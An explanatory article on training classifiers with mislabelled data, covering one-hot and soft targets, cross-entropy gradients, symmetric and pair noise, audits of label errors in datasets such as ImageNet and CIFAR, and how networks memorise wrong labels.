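# Learning from mislabelled training data: one-hot targets, soft targets and label noise

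## What is a mislabelled example, and what does a classifier learn from a label?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It learns from examples that each have a label recording their class, such as a photograph labelled "husky" or a message labelled "hockey". An example is mislabelled when its label differs from its true class. Such errors are called label noise, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. Standard training uses one-hot targets, which push the classifier to give all its probability to the recorded class, even when that class is wrong. A soft target spreads the probability among several classes, which allows for the possibility that the label is wrong.

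### From a photograph to a loss

Take a neural network with three classes to choose from: husky, wolf and truck. For a photo of a husky it computes one raw score, or logit, per class; suppose these are 2 for husky, 1 for wolf and −1 for truck. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

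Here the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which give probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The network predicts husky, the class with the highest probability.

Training compares these probabilities with a target, a vector with one entry per class. If the recorded label is husky, the one-hot target is (1, 0, 0). A soft target for the same photo might be (0.80, 0.18, 0.02), which gives husky the highest probability but also reflects the animal's resemblance to a wolf. Some soft targets come from votes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) had at least 11 people classify each object and used the shares of their votes as the target. Others come from a fixed recipe, such as the equal shares of label smoothing, or from another model's predictions.

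The usual measure of mismatch between a target q and the probabilities p is the cross-entropy loss, −Σ_k q_k ln p_k. With a one-hot target, only the term for the recorded class remains, so the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that class's probability. The loss for the husky photo is 0.35 if it is recorded as a husky, 1.35 if it is recorded as a wolf, and 3.35 if it is recorded as a truck. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss. With a one-hot target, this means raising the probability of the recorded class towards 1. With the soft target above, the loss is 0.59 and cannot fall below 0.57, its value when the network's probabilities match the target exactly.

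A single label has little effect by itself, and what the network learns depends on the combined labels of similar examples. Imagine 100 husky photos so alike that the network has to give them all the same prediction, with 80 labelled husky and 20 labelled wolf. The prediction with the lowest total loss is 0.8 for husky and 0.2 for wolf, so the network learns from the one-hot targets how often each label was recorded for similar examples. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) starts from the more general point that a network trained on noisy labels without any correction learns to predict the noisy labels. This doesn't reduce accuracy in the husky example, because husky still gets the highest probability.

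Real photos differ, though, and a large network can memorise each wrong label by using incidental details of the photo to fit it, despite the pattern set by similar examples. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained two pretrained image networks for 40 epochs (passes through the training set), well past the point where test accuracy peaked. By the end, the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels they had trained on.

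### Three models of label noise

The standard way to describe label noise is the transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i is labelled j. Each row sums to 1. The table below shows two such matrices for three classes. Both have a noise rate of 20% if the classes are equally common.

| True class | Symmetric: husky | Symmetric: wolf | Symmetric: truck | Pair: husky | Pair: wolf | Pair: truck |
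|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wolf | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A row is also what a network would predict for a clear member of that class if it learned the label frequencies perfectly.

The left half shows symmetric noise, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class. With K classes and noise rate ε, the diagonal entries are 1 − ε and all others are ε/(K − 1). Some experimenters instead draw the replacement label from all classes, including the true one (Li and Zhu, 2024, *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*). With ten classes, a stated noise rate of 50% then makes only 45% of labels wrong, so the same stated rate can mean different amounts of noise in two papers.

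The right half of the table shows pair noise, in which annotators mistake a class mainly for one similar class. Definitions vary here too. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a version in which two classes swap labels, as husky and wolf do, from one in which some examples of each class get the label of the next class on the list. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses the second version and describes it as a simulation of labellers who err only within very similar classes. That description fits only if similar classes are next to each other on the list. In the usual order of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, some ships are labelled as trucks, which is a plausible mistake, but some automobiles are labelled as birds. Other experimenters choose the pairs by hand. Li and Zhu list bird to airplane and, for handwritten digits,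 3 to 8 and 7 to 1.

How hard a dataset is to learn from depends on how the wrong labels are distributed, as well as on the noise rate. Han and colleagues compare two cases with five classes. Under symmetric noise at 50%, half of a class's examples keep the true label and each of the other four labels gets 12.5%, so the true label leads by 37.5 percentage points. Under pair noise at 45%, where all the wrong labels go to one other class, the lead is only 10 points. Above 50%, pair noise gives the wrong class more labels than the right one, and no one can tell from the labels alone which is correct. With symmetric noise over ten classes, the true label stays the most common one until the noise rate reaches 90%.

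Both matrices assign the same error probabilities to every example in a class. Patrini and colleagues call this an approximation that suits fine-grained classes, such as dog breeds, which non-experts confuse whatever the photo. In the third model, instance-dependent noise, the probabilities depend on the individual example, so no single matrix can describe them. For instance, a husky far off in the snow is more likely to be labelled a wolf than one on a sofa. Simulations of this noise concentrate the errors near the boundary between classes, tie them to parts of the image, or give subgroups different noise rates.

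Human errors show features of all three kinds of noise. When paid workers relabelled the CIFAR-10 training images, Wei and colleagues found that the workers confused most classes with one or a few similar ones, especially truck with automobile. The workers also made roughly symmetric errors at a low rate, and the chances of each error varied with the image. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. Li and colleagues report that in a human-labelled version of it, 35% of the wrong labels name another class in the same superclass, compared with about 4% expected under symmetric noise.

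### How a noise-injection experiment works

Most of the evidence on one-hot and soft targets comes from experiments in which researchers add the errors themselves. They take a dataset whose labels they treat as correct, choose a transition matrix, and redraw the training labels at random according to its rows. They leave the images and the test labels unchanged. They then train a network on the corrupted labels and measure its test accuracy, the share of test examples for which the top prediction matches the label. Since they know which labels they changed, they can also count how many wrong labels the network has memorised. They repeat the experiment with new random draws to see how much of a difference in results is due to chance.

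In a typical case, Han and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, five times per setting, and averaged the test accuracy over the last ten epochs. Ordinary training reached 76% with 20% symmetric noise, 49% with 50% symmetric noise, and 50% with 45% pair noise.

The choice of the last ten epochs matters. In their runs on handwritten digits, the accuracy of ordinary training first rose to a very high level and then fell as the network learned the wrong labels, so a paper that reports the best epoch will show much less damage than one that reports the final epoch. Results may also depend on whether the validation set, the held-out examples on which researchers tune their settings, contains wrong labels. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses a validation set without errors. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy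 label detection methods*, leave the errors in because someone with a noisy dataset usually has no clean examples to tune on. Clean validation labels probably make any method that needs careful tuning look better than it would in practice.

Four datasets recur in this literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of vehicles and animals, 50,000 of them for training and 10,000 for testing.
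- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, with only 500 training images each.
- ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million images; *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes how its organisers carved out the subset that most papers mean by the name, 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.
- 20 Newsgroups consists of messages from 20 online discussion groups, and the label is the group in which a message appeared.

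*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes a trade-off between injected and real label noise. Injected noise allows a test on clean labels but may not resemble real mistakes, whereas a dataset with real mistakes tends to have them in its test set as well. Even when the noise is injected, the test labels are only roughly clean, because the datasets that experimenters treat as clean also contain errors.

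### Where wrong labels come from, and how common they are

Expert labelling is too expensive for large datasets. Patrini and colleagues name two usual substitutes, non-expert crowd workers and search engines, where the query that found an image becomes its label. Automatic rules and, more recently, language models also supply labels. Human annotators get tired or misread the instructions, and sometimes the class definitions are flawed. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found overlapping and ambiguous class definitions, a problem that more careful annotators could not have fixed.

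Counting the errors requires a second round of labelling, and auditors differ in how they run it. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels in ten datasets. They showed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets, to five crowd workers and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three endorsed it. The workers never saw errors that the algorithm missed, so the researchers present their figures as lower bounds. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared CIFAR-10's test labels with about 50 human votes per image. Larson and Leach (2026) carried out the largest of these audits in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewing every page of a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories,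 including the training set.

| Dataset | Labels covered | Share wrong | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 test images | at least 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images | 0.8% | Guo, 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 test images | at least 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7,532 test messages | at least 1.09% | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 |
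| ImageNet | 50,000 validation images | at least 5.83% | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 |
| ImageNet | the same images | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues, 2026 |
| RVL-CDIP | all 400,000 documents | about 10.5% | Larson and Leach, 2026 |

The two ImageNet figures differ by a factor of two, partly because the later audit covered every image and partly because the audits define "wrong" differently. A third of the images show objects of several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and so have more than one right answer. The 2021 count of 2,916 errors includes 597 images in which most workers saw both the recorded class and the algorithm's alternative. In the 2026 audit, by contrast, a label counts as correct if its class is among the prominent objects in the image. Of the roughly 6,000 labels that fail this more lenient test, nearly a third belong to images that show none of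 the 1,000 classes, so no label would be correct. Guo checked the same labels against two independent relabellings and got error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%; the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. I would treat any single error rate for ImageNet as accurate to within a few percentage points at best.

Text datasets can have more labelling errors. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues drew 160 examples from each of four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. Experts reviewed the cases where language models disagreed with the label, and found between 6.2% and 21.2% of the labels wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports that about 42% of labels are wrong in two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, though the samples are small and a formula can be wrong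 in many more ways than a class label.

Nearly all of these audits cover test or validation data, but soft targets are meant to limit the harm from errors in training data. Volkov and colleagues explicitly make no claim about ImageNet's training set. For training sets gathered from the web, Li and Zhu report error rates, estimated from checked subsets, of about 18% for Food-101N, 20% for WebVision and 38.5% for Clothing1M, whose labels are keywords from the text around pictures in online shops.

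RVL-CDIP is the exception, and its error rate varies widely by category, with 1.5% of labels wrong among résumés and 31.3% among letters. The pages come from tobacco litigation archives whose tags were already unreliable, and the dataset's makers never published category definitions. Yet the best reported accuracy on its test set, measured against the original labels, is 98.8%. If about a tenth of those labels are wrong, a model can score that high only by reproducing most of the errors. Duplicates explain some of this, since 35% of the test documents have a near-copy in the training set, but the rest suggests that many of the errors follow a pattern that a classifier can learn.

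## Why does a wrong one-hot label do so much damage, especially between similar classes?

The cross-entropy gradient for each logit is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the target, so a wrong label produces the largest gradients on examples that the network already classifies well. With a one-hot target the gradient never reaches zero, and a large network can make it negligible only by memorising the wrong label. The drop in test accuracy depends on how many similar examples have correct labels, and on whether the wrong labels are all for the same class, as they tend to be when two classes look alike.

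### Prediction minus target

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, and that effect passes through the logits. To find it, write the loss in terms of the logits. The logarithm of a softmax probability is ln p_k = z_k − ln Σ_j exp(z_j), and the entries of the target sum to 1, so

L = −Σ_k q_k ln p_k = −Σ_k q_k z_k + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

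The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is −q_k. The derivative of the second is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k again. Together they give

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative entry raises a logit and a positive entry lowers it.

Suppose that a partly trained network sees a photo of a husky and predicts 0.90 for husky, 0.08 for wolf and 0.02 for truck. The gradient depends on which label someone recorded:

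| Recorded label | Husky logit | Wolf logit | Truck logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (correct) | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Wolf | 0.90 | −0.92 | 0.02 | 2.53 |
| Truck | 0.90 | 0.08 | −0.98 | 3.91 |

The correct label raises the husky logit with a strength of 0.10, and the wrong label "wolf" lowers it with a strength of 0.90. One wrong label therefore cancels nine correct ones on photos like this. The ratio is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class, so it gets worse as the network improves: at a prediction of 0.99 for husky, one wrong label cancels 99 correct ones. (A soft target would weaken the wrong pull, because it leaves some probability on husky.)

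The same formula holds for the whole network. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) write the gradient on the weights as a sum over examples. Each example contributes p − q multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the input and the current weights, so a wrong label affects the gradient only through p − q.

In the last row of the table, a husky labelled "truck" has a higher loss than a husky labelled "wolf" and produces a slightly larger gradient. On its own, a mistake between similar classes is therefore milder, so it must do more harm because of how it combines with other examples.

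### Why the pull never reaches zero

The gradient is zero only when the prediction equals the target. A one-hot target requires a probability of exactly 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, which no finite logits can produce because exp(z) is positive for every finite z. With three classes, if the logit of the recorded class leads both others by g, its probability is 1/(1 + 2e^−g). The gradient on that logit is then 1.3% of its maximum size at a lead of 5 and 0.009% at a lead of 10. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) points out that this loss therefore keeps pushing training examples away from the boundary between classes even after the network classifies them correctly.

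When a husky is mislabelled as a wolf, the pull toward wolf stays near full strength as long as the network predicts husky. It drops to a tenth of full strength only when the network gives wolf a probability of 0.9.

Correctly labelled examples can limit the effect of wrong labels. In the earlier example of 100 near-identical husky photos, 80 are labelled "husky" and 20 "wolf". When the model predicts 0.8 for husky and 0.2 for wolf on every photo, the correct labels raise the husky logit with a total strength of 80 × 0.2 = 16, and the wrong ones lower it with 20 × 0.8 = 16. The wrong labels are a fifth of the total but account for half of the gradient magnitude on that logit. The two effects cancel, so training stops there, with husky still the top prediction.

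But the gradients cancel only when added together. Each of the 20 mislabelled photos still has a large gradient, and a network with enough weights can lower the loss further by memorising those photos individually.

Vitaly Feldman formally defined memorisation, and Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out his definition in their survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*. The definition compares many networks trained with an example to many trained without it. The memorisation score is the share of the first group that predict the example's recorded label, minus the share of the second group that do. If 99% of the networks trained with the mislabelled husky call it a wolf and 5% of the others do, the score is 0.94. A rare but correctly labelled example, such as a husky with an unusual coat, can also have a high score. Li, Luo and colleagues criticise existing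 work for treating these cases alike, even though memorising the unusual husky helps a network classify other unusual huskies, while memorising the wrong label has no benefit.

### How networks memorise wrong labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made memorisation a central topic with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in which they trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random class. Nothing in the photos predicts such labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising each one. A small version of the image network Inception, with 1.65 million weights, fitted all 50,000 random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the 10% expected from guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 86%.

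The result also held for other architectures and a larger dataset. Three other networks fitted at least 99.3% of the random CIFAR-10 labels. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet without any settings adjusted for the purpose, and still about 90% with dropout and weight decay, two common techniques against overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also randomized each CIFAR-10 label with a set probability, which they varied between 0 and 1. At every probability, the networks fitted the corrupted training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily as the probability increased.

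*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that these results are a puzzle for theories of learning because the same network has a low training error with both true and random labels, but a low test error only with the true ones. In practice, this also means that developers cannot tell from a training accuracy of 100% whether the labels were right.

Experiments with random labels show what a network can memorise, but not when it memorises if most labels are correct. Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the noise. The researchers also counted the images for which a tiny change to the pixels altered the predicted class. This count rose sharply once the networks began fitting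 the noise, which suggests that the boundaries between classes had begun to bend around single examples. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards.

The gradient explains this order. At the start of training, a three-class network predicts about a third for each class on every photo. A correct label then pushes the husky logit up with a strength of 0.67, and a wrong label pushes it down with a strength of 0.33. The 20 wrong labels among the 100 photos therefore supply only 11% of the total push on that logit, and the network learns "husky". As its predictions improve, each correct label pushes less and each wrong label pushes more, until the wrong labels supply half of the total, as computed above.

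Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier. Their data form two round clusters in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples, and a fixed share of the labels is random. If the clusters are tight enough, gradient descent first moves towards the correct separator, and accuracy rises even on the examples with wrong labels. Meanwhile the pulls of the correctly labelled examples shrink and those of the mislabelled ones grow. Eventually the classifier memorises every wrong label by using the many directions unrelated to the difference between the clusters. Since a linear model shows both phases, memorisation needs only a loss of this kind and enough dimensions, not a deep network.

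A 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random went through the same two phases. Early in training, it predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photos, but later it predicted the wrong labels instead. Stopping training at the right moment can avoid part of the damage, though finding that moment requires held-out data with reliable labels.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured memorisation in networks trained on ordinary labels. They gave each ImageNet training image a second label, drawn at random from 100,000, and trained an extra layer to predict it from the features the network computes just before its final classification. Training this layer did not affect the rest of the network, which learned only the normal classes. After 90 epochs the layer predicted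 about 70% of the random labels correctly. It had failed to fit them using the untrained network's features, so training on the classes had created the information it used. The layer's accuracy began to rise shortly before epoch 20, about when the network's training and test accuracy started to diverge.

This shows that the network's features identify most training images individually, as they must for it to memorise a wrong label, but not that it has memorised any particular error. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Becker and colleagues added a penalty that removed this information from the final features. The penalty improved test accuracy substantially on ImageNet with added label noise, and by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, with the original labels. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and brought no gain on small subsets of ImageNet. Their explanation is that small datasets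 contain many valid examples with few or no close relatives, which a network has to memorise to do well on similar test images. Suppressing memorisation therefore does the most harm where data are scarce. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing each lowered the random-label score as well.

A network that memorises wrong labels also retains more information about the true classes than its test accuracy suggests. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly shuffled labels, in most cases until the networks fitted nearly all the labels. For each layer, they summarised the features of each recorded class by their main directions of variation, and assigned test images to the class whose directions fitted best. With one exception, this rule beat the network's predictions in at least one layer, even though it relied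 on the same corrupted labels. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it more than doubled the test accuracy in the best case. The networks were trained without the usual precautions against overfitting, so their accuracy was unusually low and easy to beat. Still, a good part of the damage seems to lie in how the network maps its features to labels, and less in the features themselves.

### Does one-hot training amplify label errors?

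One-hot targets amplify the effect of label noise on the gradient. When 20% of the labels are wrong, they can contribute 50% of the gradient. It is usually an exaggeration to say that one-hot targets also amplify the effect of noise on the errors a trained classifier makes on new examples.

The first case is unlimited data, where every kind of photo occurs many times with independently drawn labels and the network cannot tell the copies apart. As with the 100 husky photos, the gradients sum to zero when the predicted probability of each class equals the share of its label, so one-hot training recovers the noisy class probabilities. The top prediction is correct as long as the correct label is more common than each wrong one. If a wrong label is more common, the network predicts that class instead, and more data only makes this error more consistent.

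*Label Noise* (2024) calls the corresponding property in learning theory "immunity". Under symmetric noise, a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors on the noisy labels also makes the fewest possible on the clean ones, so someone with enough data could ignore the noise.

Real networks come close to this ideal when they have enough data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a set of correctly labelled examples and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. At that ratio, about 11% of the MNIST labels were correct, compared with 10% if all the labels had been random, yet a small network still classified over 90% of test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

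Two features of the design help explain these scores. First, the number of correct labels never fell, whereas in the usual experiment every wrong label replaces a correct one. Second, most of the added examples were repeats of the same images with different labels, which no network can memorise because it has to give identical images the same prediction. Rolnick and colleagues checked the second point by adding new MNIST images instead of repeats to a small training set, and found practically the same accuracy. The network needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 with fifty.

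When a network does fit its training set perfectly, it tends to reproduce the noise. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, animals and objects, and labelled 30% of the cats as objects. Cats are a tenth of the dataset, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. A network trained to zero training error then classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, even though no label identified the cats. The best possible classifier would have classified every cat as an animal, since 70% of the cat labels were right. The network instead behaved as if it drew each test cat's label from the noisy distribution.

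In this experiment the error rate on new cats roughly matched the noise rate on the training cats. The network reproduced the noise, whereas a classifier that averaged over similar examples would have cancelled it. Nakkiran and Bansal found the same pattern in decision trees and other methods that fit their training data exactly. They proved it for the simplest of these, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. They don't expect more data to remove the problem if the model grows with the dataset and keeps fitting it perfectly. The ideal case above therefore needs a limit on memorisation as well as plenty of data.

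The CIFAR-10 results of Han and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. A network that copied the noise exactly and made no other mistakes would score 80% with 20% symmetric noise, 50% with 50% symmetric noise and 55% with 45% pair noise. Their network scored 76%, 49% and 50% respectively.

Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analyses a theoretical model in which a kind of image appears l times in a training set of n examples, each time with its own noisy label. A network that memorises these labels predicts each class as often as it occurs among them. If a kind of husky appears three times and is labelled "wolf" twice, the network predicts "wolf" for such huskies two thirds of the time, even when the noise rate in the whole dataset is low. Liu shows that the added test error grows at least in proportion to the noise rate times l²/n². Common kinds of image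 account for more of the total added error, but they have enough labels to reveal the true class. If a rare kind has only three labels and two are wrong, no method can recover the true class from those labels.

### Why similar classes suffer more

The same averaging explains most of the difference between symmetric and pair noise. The figures below are calculated from the definitions for ten classes and a 40% noise rate. The examples in each group are so similar that the network can only predict the group's most common label.

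| | Symmetric noise | Pair noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of correct labels | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected share of the most likely wrong label | 0.044 | 0.40 |
| Chance that a wrong label wins or ties among 11 examples | about 2% | about 25% |
| Chance that a wrong label wins or ties among 101 examples | practically zero | about 2% |

Under symmetric noise, the 40% of labels that are wrong are divided among nine classes, so a wrong class is unlikely to get as many labels as the correct one. Under pair noise, they all go to the same class. The number of wrong labels is then binomial, and among 11 near-identical examples there is a 24.7% chance that at least six are wrong. It takes roughly 100 such examples under pair noise to make the correct label as safe as it is with 11 under symmetric noise. In the gradients, symmetric errors pull up nine different logits a little, and these pulls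 largely cancel between examples, while pair errors all pull up the same logit.

Symmetric noise has this advantage only to the extent that the network averages over neighbours. If the network memorises each label separately, both kinds of noise make it wrong 40% of the time. Pair noise should therefore do most of its additional harm when the network averages, but over too few examples.

Errors between similar classes may also do more harm than equally concentrated errors between dissimilar ones, because similar classes start out closer together. In the husky example, the husky logit exceeds the wolf logit by ln(0.90/0.08) = 2.4 and the truck logit by ln(0.90/0.02) = 3.8. Each wrong label changes the final layer's weights in proportion to the photo's features, so it shifts the predictions for all photos with similar features, including correctly labelled ones. Wrong "wolf" labels therefore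 have to shift the logits less than wrong "truck" labels would before the model misclassifies correctly labelled huskies. For a husky that already looks like a wolf, a very small shift may be enough.

Experiments comparing random and related-class noise support the first argument better than the second. Liu and colleagues report results for ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-100, taken from an earlier paper. With 20% noise, test accuracy was 58.7% when the wrong labels were random and 59.2% when they named a related class. With 40% noise, it was 48.2% and 42.7%. This pattern fits the calculation, in which the correct label's lead under pair noise shrinks from 60 points to 20 as the noise rate doubles. The corresponding CIFAR-10 accuracies at 40% noise are almost equal, at 81.9% for random noise and 80.1% for related-class noise, but the two settings corrupt different shares of the labels.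 The related-class noise follows a scheme by Patrini and colleagues that corrupts only five of the ten classes, so only about 20% of all labels are wrong.

The most detailed recent comparison is on text. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a language model with about 395 million weights to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. Another language model wrote all 2,818 training messages and their labels, as well as 1,065 test messages. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels with either a random other option or the wrong option to which models trained on the clean labels gave the most probability. The second method is pair noise with partners chosen for their similarity.

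| Training labels | Labels changed | Test accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (average of four runs) | 0 | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
| Symmetric noise, 10% | 263 | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| Symmetric noise, 20% | 548 | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| Symmetric noise, 40% | 1,103 | 78.1% | −24.3 points |
| Pair noise, 20% | 548 | 79.4% | −7.2 points |

At a 20% noise rate, pair noise lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and symmetric noise by 3.4. The pair noise did nearly as much damage as 40% symmetric noise. The researchers estimated that the model trained with 20% pair noise was as accurate as one trained on 455 clean examples, compared with 1,098 for 20% symmetric noise. With half the training set, the drop in accuracy from 20% symmetric noise grew from 3.4 points to 5.6.

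The model was overconfident when trained on clean labels and underconfident in all the noisy runs, as expected if it had partly learned the noisy label frequencies. It was less underconfident with pair noise than with symmetric noise at the same rate, but only because its accuracy was lower. Mean confidence was almost the same in the two runs (72% and 71%), so a user couldn't tell from the model's confidence that it was wrong more often with pair noise.

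The gap of 4 points between the two kinds of noise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each noisy result comes from a single run with one random seed. The four clean runs differ by only about 0.1 points, but two runs on a fifth of the data differ by 2.3. The training used a loss designed for calibration instead of plain cross-entropy, and it adjusted the model's confidence on a sample that also contained wrong labels, which may account for some of the underconfidence. Choosing the confusable partners from the test messages could also have exaggerated the harm of pair noise.

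Khan and Misri also trained a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and letter sequences, three times on each set of corrupted labels. The repeated runs give some reassurance about the results. The classifier lost 6.9 points with 20% symmetric noise and 10.1 with 20% pair noise. At 40% noise, it lost 19.5 and 35.1 points respectively, so the gap widened as the noise approached the level at which correct labels lose their majority.

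Pair noise is also slightly more realistic than symmetric noise for this dataset. A language model from a different family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 33 of these cases it had to choose among named options, and it picked the confusable partner in 16 of those 33. The researchers estimate by interpolation that, if training labels contain errors at the same rate, pair noise would lower performance by about 1.3 points and symmetric noise by about 0.1.

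The study cannot show whether the similarity between partners caused any of the harm. Pair noise differed from symmetric noise in two ways, because it concentrated the wrong labels on one option and that option was easy to confuse with the correct one. Separating the two effects would require a run in which every option had a fixed partner chosen at random.

Rolnick and colleagues had come close to such a test on MNIST. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, they made some wrong digits more common than others, choosing either the digits a network most easily confuses with the true one, those it least often confuses with it, or random digits. The choice made little difference, though random digits did slightly more harm than confusable ones. Concentrating the errors on particular digits did matter, but accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong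 digit was nearly as frequent as the correct one. Similarity might matter more among dog breeds or customer requests, because handwritten digits are easy to tell apart and few test images lie near a boundary where a small shift could change their class. For now, there is good evidence that concentrated errors do more damage, but none that similarity adds to it.

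## How do soft targets limit the pull of one wrong label?

A soft target gives the recorded class a probability below 1, so a wrong label pulls the network less strongly, and the pull stops once the predicted probability matches the target. The recorded class still has the largest share, so the target alone doesn't correct the label, and the network has to learn the true class from other examples. Some researchers keep one-hot targets and change the loss so that a label counts for less when it contradicts a confident prediction. This can reduce the effect of wrong labels much more, but it can also stop the network from learning difficult classes.

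### A table of targets

Szegedy and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced the simplest soft target, label smoothing. It mixes the one-hot target with an equal share for each of the K classes:

q_k = (1 − α) y_k + α/K

Here y_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The recorded class gets 1 − α + α/K, so with α = 0.1 and ten classes it gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. The purpose of smoothing was to prevent overconfidence, not to handle label noise. On ImageNet, smoothing with α = 0.1 lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

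Label smoothing is one case of a more general recipe, a table with one target row for each recorded label. Lu, Xu and He (2023), in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, write such a table as a matrix that turns the one-hot target into a soft one. The identity matrix leaves the one-hot target as it is, and label smoothing adds the same small number to every entry of a scaled-down identity matrix. A similarity-based table has larger entries where two classes resemble each other. Here are all three for the husky example, with the probabilities in the order husky, wolf, truck:

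| Recorded label | One-hot | Even | Similarity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | (1, 0, 0) | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.80, 0.18, 0.02) |
| Wolf | (0, 1, 0) | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | (0.18, 0.80, 0.02) |
| Truck | (0, 0, 1) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) |

Both soft tables move 0.20 of the probability off the recorded label. The even table needs α = 0.3 to do this, because the formula gives a third of α back to the recorded class. A fixed table gives every photo labelled "wolf" the same target, whereas targets from votes or a second model vary from photo to photo.

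### What changes in the gradient

The gradient on each logit is still the prediction minus the target, and a positive entry still lowers the logit. For the earlier husky photo, with predictions of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the three kinds of target give these gradients:

| Recorded label | Target | Husky logit | Wolf logit | Truck logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf (wrong) | One-hot | 0.90 | −0.92 | 0.02 |
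| Wolf (wrong) | Even | 0.80 | −0.72 | −0.08 |
| Wolf (wrong) | Similarity-based | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.00 |
| Husky (correct) | One-hot | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Husky (correct) | Even | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Husky (correct) | Similarity-based | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

With the wrong label, the even target cuts the push away from husky from 0.90 to 0.80, and the similarity-based target cuts it to 0.72, so most of the wrong pull remains in both cases. The reduction equals the share that the target gives the true class, so the similarity-based target does better only when the true class is one of those it gives a larger share. If someone had labelled this husky "truck", the two soft targets would have worked equally well.

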